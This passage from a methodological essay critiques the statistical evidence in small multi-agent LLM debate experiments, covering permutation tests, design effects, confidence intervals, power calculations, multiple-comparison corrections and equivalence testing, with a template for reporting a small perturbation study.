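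The sharp drops have the same problem. The full system's quality rarely fell sharply at a shock, so it was probably steadier, but the baseline's quality may have been fluctuating throughout the debates. Masłowski and Chudziak could partly check this without running new debates by counting falls of at least 0.20 between neighboring turns where no shock occurred. If the baseline's quality fell just as often between those turns, the shocks would explain little of its instability.

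In HDE, the choice of injected question influenced some scores. In the ablation, Masłowski and Chudziak report that the full system's agents referred to their opponents' frameworks in 60% of turns when the question was about the scientist. The average over the two questions was 45%, so the figure for the question about pushing must have been 30%. Without an undisturbed debate for comparison, nobody can tell whether the first question raised the rate or the second lowered it.

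A better version of the experiment would take few resources. The program could save each team's debate after turn 3 and continue it five times, once with each of the three questions, once with a harmless question and once with no question. All five continuations would share the same opening, so if the virtue ethicists were already moving toward theology at turn 3, that movement would appear in all of them.

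HDE's experiment with students has its own comparison groups, so it does not depend on an undisturbed debate. The 22 students justified their view of the trolley problem before and after reading a debate or an AI tutor's output, and Masłowski and Chudziak scored the complexity of the students' arguments from 0 to 6. The average score rose by 2.20 points among students who read a mixed debate, by 0.20 with an ordinary chatbot and by 0.40 with a tutor that searched philosophical texts. It fell by 0.29 among those who read the virtue ethicists' debate.

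Masłowski and Chudziak describe the result as an 11-fold improvement, which is 2.20 divided by 0.20. That ratio is fragile because the chatbot group hardly changed, and comparing against the other tutor instead would halve it. Difference-in-differences is more stable and puts the mixed debate's gain 1.8 to 2.5 points above each alternative's. But each group had only five to seven students, so one or two unusual students could have shifted an average considerably.

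## Drawing conclusions from a few debates

In the HDE comparison, the three mixed debates each had an ArCo score of 1.00, and the three among virtue ethicists had scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.17. Masłowski and Chudziak do not state how many times they ran each combination of system and question, but they report one score for each and count the eight combinations in their ablation as eight debates, so the comparison appears to have three debates per system.

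A permutation test shows how much evidence three against three can provide. It starts by supposing that the system made no difference, so that the six scores would have been the same under any labels. The tester lists every way to divide the scores into two groups of three, which gives

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 divisions

The p-value is the share of divisions that separate the groups at least as much as the real one does. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect. Only the real division puts the three highest scores in the mixed group, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 if the tester predicted the direction of the difference. A two-sided test allows for either direction, so it also counts the division that puts the three lowest scores in the mixed group, giving p = 2/20 = 0.10. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With three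 debates per system, no set of scores could have reached that level in a two-sided test.

Both systems faced the same three questions, so a paired test fits the design better. The tester may then swap labels only within a question, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements and a p-value of 1/8 one-sided or 2/8 two-sided. A few more debates would have made a large difference:

| Debates per system | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p, paired |
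|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, faced the same limit in an experiment with three runs per condition. They note that the lowest possible p-value was 0.10 and call the result exploratory.

The recovery scores are even weaker evidence. Only one of the six debates recovered, and it would be in the mixed group in half of all possible ways of dividing the debates into the two groups, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5.

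### Counting turns instead of debates

Each debate had six turns after the injection, so each system has 18 scored turns. The mixed teams were coherent in all 18 and the virtue ethicists in one. If a tester treats these turns as independent, Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.000000004. When each of the six debates counted once, the p-value was 0.10.

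But turns from the same debate depend on one another, and the design effect estimates how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns per debate. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if turns from the same debate are no more alike than turns from different debates, and 1 if every turn in a debate gets the same score. The effective number of observations is the number of turns divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and the 18 turns count as 18 / 5.5 ≈ 3.3 observations.

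| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective observations from 18 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The value of 0.9 is an assumption. HDE's results cannot provide a good estimate, because the mixed debates don't vary at all and the others contain a single coherent turn. Other tasks give some idea of the range. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Repeated attempts at the same problem had correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. Correlations in that range would make 18 turns equivalent to only 3.1 to 4.6 independent observations, though turns in a debate may behave differently.

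Ignoring the dependence changes the conclusions more in some datasets than in others. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) examined 202 conversations between people and language models and found 65 associations between turn-level measures and labels that passed a standard screening. Only 35 remained after corrections for dependence, though one of the four users had produced 79.1% of the data. In three public collections of conversations, the corrections removed at most 5.3% of the findings. The effect depends on how persistent the scores are, and HDE's are very persistent, with all six turns getting the same score in five of its six debates.

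Counting each agent as a separate observation has the same flaw. Zheng and colleagues gave identical copies of a model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion on an unrelated budget problem. Their answers changed more than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. In one scenario, answers changed more in each of the eight runs with discussion than in any of the five without it. Only one of the 1,287 ways to split the 13 runs into groups of eight and five gives that result, so p = 0.0008. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group is one observation. An HDE debate among four philosophers therefore counts once. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) also counts each run once in its experiments, in which ten agents talked for 15 turns while events occurred at fixed points.

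### Intervals for a handful of debates

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that the data leave plausible. Suppose a debate succeeds if at least half of its turns after the injection are coherent. HDE's mixed teams then have three successes in three debates. The textbook 95% interval for a success rate p from n debates is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 1, the square root is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if three debates were enough to prove that the mixed teams never fail.

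An exact interval avoids this. Its lower limit L is the success rate at which three successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time, so L³ = 0.025 and L = 0.29. The mixed teams' true success rate could therefore be as low as 29%. By the same reasoning, the virtue ethicists, who had no successes in three debates, could have a true success rate as high as 71%.

The table compares five 95% intervals for two small samples.

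| Method | 3 successes in 3 | 9 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 100% to 100% | 71% to 109% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 60% to 98% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 40% to 99% | 59% to 98% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 29% to 100% | 55% to nearly 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

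Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is stricter about very small samples. Arawjo's program, evalstats, uses the Wilson interval for success rates with 15 or more observations and reports no statistics for fewer. A tester with three debates can still report all three results and the exact interval, which contains the true success rate at least as often as stated at any sample size.

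The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. For debates, the tester should draw whole debates, because drawing single turns would again wrongly treat them as independent. But even this clustered version fails with very few debates. With three debates per system, every sample from HDE's mixed debates has a mean ArCo of 1.00, and every sample from the virtue ethicists' has a mean between 0 and 0.17. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from 0.83 to 1.00, which is misleadingly narrow for so few debates.

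*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this failure on coding tasks from different software repositories. With 40 tasks from eight repositories, clustered 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. The figure fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

### When every debate gets a perfect score

All eight debates in HDE's ablation had an ArCo of 1.00, the maximum, whichever parts of the system were switched on. Masłowski and Chudziak interpret this as a sign that the parts do not interfere with one another. But if a version without identity retrieval already scores 1.00, the score cannot show any improvement from adding it, and would show harm only if that harm pushed a turn below the three-keyword threshold.

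The sample is also too small to rule out frequent failures. Each version had only two debates, and a version that fails in 30% of debates would pass both 49% of the time. Even if the tester treats all eight debates as coming from one system, the exact 95% confidence interval for the pass rate extends down to 63%.

Running more debates would not help much because the scores are already at their maximum. To make the test harder, the tester could attack the doctrines more directly, allow more turns after the injection, or replace the keyword count with a checklist that has intermediate scores. The tester should try several perturbation strengths in a pilot and choose one at which the baseline sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

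### The student study

The people in HDE's student study are independent of one another in a way that turns are not, but there are few of them. Masłowski and Chudziak recruited the 22 students through an anonymous online survey and assigned them to four groups at random. The score for a student's written argument combined up to two points each for range of perspectives, use of philosophical concepts and structure. The students also took a short quiz at the end. Multiplying each average gain by the size of the group shows how many points lie behind it:

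| Material | Students | Average gain | Total points gained | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tutor that searched philosophical texts | 5 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Debate among virtue ethicists | 7 | −0.29 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Mixed debate | 5 | 2.20 | 11 | 2.2 |

The 11-fold improvement is therefore 11 points divided by one point. If one student in the chatbot group had gained one more point, the ratio would have been 5.5. If the group had gained one point fewer, the ratio would have been undefined, because the denominator would have been 0.

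Masłowski and Chudziak also report an effect size, Cohen's d, of more than 1.0. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two groups of n people, its standard error is approximately

√(2/n + d²/(4n))

With d = 1.0 and n = 5, the standard error is √(0.40 + 0.05) = 0.67, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3. That result would be compatible with a very large benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

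They argue that an effect this large suggests more than random variation. But d measures the size of a difference, and small groups often produce large differences by chance. If the material had no effect and scores followed a bell curve, two groups of five would still differ by a d of at least 1.0 in either direction about 15% of the time.

The evidence may be stronger than this, since "more than 1.0" sets no upper limit on d. If d were 2.0, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 and exclude zero. Publishing the 22 individual gains would settle the matter, because readers could then run a permutation test. Two groups of five can be divided in 252 ways, so the test can give a p-value as low as 0.008.

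It would also help to know how many different debates the students read. If all five students in the mixed group read the same transcript, the study tested only that transcript, and they might have learned less from another debate by the same system.

Masłowski and Chudziak warn that their study was a pilot with 22 people in a single domain, and they plan a larger one covering students with different levels of philosophical knowledge. But elsewhere they say they have shown that structural diversity is a requirement for teaching. To show that, they would need evidence that other kinds of teaching fail, and a pilot in which one kind of debate taught five people well cannot provide it.

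### How many debates to run

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the number of debates needed per system is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

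| True success rates | Debates per system |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |

Fisher's exact test requires somewhat more debates, about 72 per system to distinguish 90% from 70%. These figures cover only the comparison of two systems under disturbance. Comparing their resilience also requires a clean arm for each system, and the difference between two differences is noisier than a single difference. If the clean runs vary as much as the disturbed ones, detecting a 20-point gap in resilience takes about twice as many debates in each of the four arms, or roughly 500 in total. Branching from saved debates can reduce this number considerably.

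Sample-size estimates from other evaluations can look much more encouraging. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, even with the models' randomness set to its minimum. Assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that it takes 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

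Each of those runs is an average over 500 tasks, so 9 runs means 4,500 attempts. A single debate either succeeds or fails, so its result is far noisier, with a standard deviation of 40 points at a success rate of 80%. The same calculation, n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ², where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect, gives about 63 debates per system for a difference of 20 points.

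The tester must also decide what to repeat. Qiu found that the average score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With 20 templates, doubling the number of problems from each would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. Repeating debates between the same agents can likewise add little information. HDE's mixed system was a single line-up of Aristotle, Aquinas, Mill and Bentham, and a thousand debates between them would not show whether other mixed teams do as well. A better use of the same budget would be several line-ups of each kind, more injected questions, and only two or three runs of each combination.

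How much repetition counts depends on the question the tester is asking. The KG-CFR experiment has 90 debates per condition, 30 for each of three crises. All 90 count toward a conclusion about those three crises, but for a conclusion about crises in general, debates about the same crisis partly repeat one another. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the 90 debates provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. The full system did much better in all three crises, which is reassuring, but three is a small sample of possible crises.

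A pilot can give rough estimates of the correlation and standard deviation needed for planning. After a pilot of six debates, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Since the required number of debates grows with the square of the standard deviation, the tester should plan for more debates than the pilot estimate implies.

### Many measures, and measures that change

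HDE's three experiments use at least seven measures: recovery, coherence, doctrinal accuracy, cross-referencing, argument complexity, the quiz and the change of stance. If nothing had any effect and the measures were independent, testing seven of them at the 0.05 level would give a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of at least one significant result.

The simplest protection is to name one main measure before running any debates and call the others secondary. Masłowski and Chudziak used another method for their crisis debates, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of tests. The cutoff is the largest p-value that does not exceed its own limit:

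| Rank | Invented p-value | Limit | Declared significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Four of these p-values are below 0.05, but only two remain significant after correction. The correction works only if the tester includes every test. If someone tries five measures and reports the best two, no correction based on those two alone can account for the other three.

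Changing a measure after seeing the results raises the chance of a false finding, just as adding a test does. A tester who tries two independent definitions and keeps the one with the better result has nearly a 10% chance of a false finding instead of 5%. The increase is smaller for closely related definitions, such as the two versions of ArCo. A tester who finds a flaw in a measure should still fix it, report the results under both definitions, and use the new definition to confirm the finding in new debates.

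Thresholds are also part of a measure. Masłowski and Chudziak describe the 0.20 threshold for a sharp drop in their crisis debates as uncalibrated. Reporting the number of drops at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 would show whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. Such choices are easy to disclose. Zheng and colleagues, for example, state that they did not publicly register their main outcome beforehand.

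### Showing that a disturbance did no harm

A non-significant difference between disturbed and clean debates is weak evidence of robustness, because a small enough study will produce one even if the disturbance has a real effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) includes a commitment, made before the results, not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tries to reject two possibilities:

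- The true difference is −Δ or lower.
- The true difference is +Δ or higher.

If the data reject both one-sided hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the difference probably lies within the margin. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for the overall test. An invented example shows how much the sample size and the margin matter. Two studies find that doctrinal accuracy differs by 0.02 between disturbed and clean debates, but the standard error is 0.20 in the small study and 0.03 in the large one.

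| Study | Ordinary test for a difference | Equivalence test, margin 0.05 | Equivalence test, margin 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | p = 0.92 | p = 0.44 | p = 0.34 |
| Large | p = 0.50 | p = 0.16 | p = 0.004 |

Neither study finds a difference. Only the large one shows equivalence, and only if a change of 0.10 is too small to matter. With the narrower margin, its data are inconclusive. A tester who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore pick the one that gives the result they want.

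Masłowski and Chudziak ran an equivalence test for the personal attacks in their crisis debates, where retrieving doctrine should not help, and got p = 0.043. They conclude that the agents' engagement with one another was comparable under the full KG-CFR system and the baseline. But they do not state the equivalence margin, so the result could mean that the systems differed by less than 0.02 or by less than 0.30.

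The size of the margin matters especially here because, over whole debates, the full system's interaction score was 0.10 to 0.18 higher than the baseline's. If the equivalence test used the same score, either most of that gap disappeared during personal attacks or the margin was wide enough to include it.

The test also compares the two systems with each other. The insults could have badly impaired both by the same amount, so equivalence between them would not show that either one withstood the attack. To show that, the tester would have to compare each system with its own clean runs.

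Other studies show how to justify a margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gaps of interest were 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

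If testers cannot justify an equivalence margin in advance, they can report the narrowest margin the data would support, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). This margin is a limit on the size of the effect, and testers should not use it to claim equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats one result as inconclusive because its limit, ±0.427, was too wide to be useful.

Repeated runs can also make equivalence look easier to prove than it is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 percentage points, based on three paired runs. Those runs differed only because of random variation on the server, so their small spread does not measure how much results would vary on other tasks.

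Showing equivalence usually takes more debates than detecting a large difference. Suppose doctrinal accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.25 between debates and the disturbance has no effect. Showing that the arms differ by less than 0.10 on average, with 80% power, takes about 108 debates in each arm. If the tester branches from saved debates, and the difference between branches has a standard deviation of 0.15, about 20 saved debates are enough.

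### What more debates cannot repair

A larger sample reduces random error but leaves a systematic error exactly as it was. Suppose a judge gives one system's messages 0.03 more than they deserve, because it likes their structure, and the two systems are equally good. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between debates, the study will typically look like this:

| Debates per system | False difference | p-value |
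|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | Far below 0.001 |

The crisis experiment has enough debates to rule out chance as the reason the baseline had more sharp drops than the full system. The baseline's rate of 75 in 90 has a Wilson interval of 74% to 90%, and the full system's rate of 4 in 90 has an interval of 2% to 11%. But running 270 more debates with the same judge and no clean arm would not show whether the judge scored both systems fairly or whether the shocks caused the drops.

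The problem remains even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. Arawjo recommends correcting the results with a random sample of human labels, and evalstats requires at least 15 labels.

A keyword score can fail in the same way. If the injected question contains "lever", a thousand debates will only give a precise estimate of how often philosophers repeat the word. Rodrigues could have run his travel-planning agents ten thousand times and, by counting mentions, still mistaken reported errors for real ones. With a small budget, the tester should therefore read transcripts and check the measure before running more debates.

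### Reporting a small study

The template below is for an inexpensive study. In the invented example, the tester saves six trolley debates after turn 3, then continues each one three times with the surgeon and three times with the harmless announcement about a stamp collector. The Kantian speaks three times after each injection, so each saved debate provides nine scored turns per arm.

| What to report | Invented example |
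|---|---|
| The question | Does the surgeon lower the Kantian's doctrinal accuracy more than a harmless announcement does? |
| Unit of analysis | The saved debate. There are 6, with 3 continuations per arm (36 in total). |
| What varied | The opening arguments and the model's randomness. The model, the doctrines, the dilemma and the surgeon's announcement stayed the same. |
| Main measure | Share of the Kantian's turns after the injection that pass the checklist. The tester fixed the checklist before the first run. |
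| Changes and exclusions | None. All 36 continuations received their announcement. |
| Every result | Change in accuracy for each saved debate: −0.11, −0.11, −0.11, −0.22, −0.22, −0.33 |
| Size of the effect | Mean −0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to −0.09 |
| Test | Paired permutation test, two-sided, p = 2/64 = 0.03 |
| Other measures | Coherence and recovery, both secondary, with all results in an appendix |
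| Check on the scoring | Two people who know Kant's ethics scored 40 turns without seeing the arm. The report gives their agreement with the judge in each arm. |
| Limits | One model, one dilemma, one perturbation and one reading of Kant |
| Materials | All transcripts, prompts, judge replies and code |

The tester can conclude that this announcement made this Kantian agent less faithful to its doctrine in debates like these six. The study is too narrow to support conclusions about Kantian agents in general, let alone multi-agent debate.

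Pilots are better for finding failures than for ruling them out. One debate in which the Kantian agent starts arguing from the number of lives saved proves that the system can fail this way, but not how often it does. Ten debates without such a failure still leave an exact upper confidence limit of 31% on the failure rate. A pilot can also show that the injection works, that scores are not clustered at the top of the scale, and that a large effect justifies a larger study.

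HDE's six debates are a pilot of this kind. The large gap in ArCo justifies a larger study but does not yet show that mixing doctrines caused the gap.
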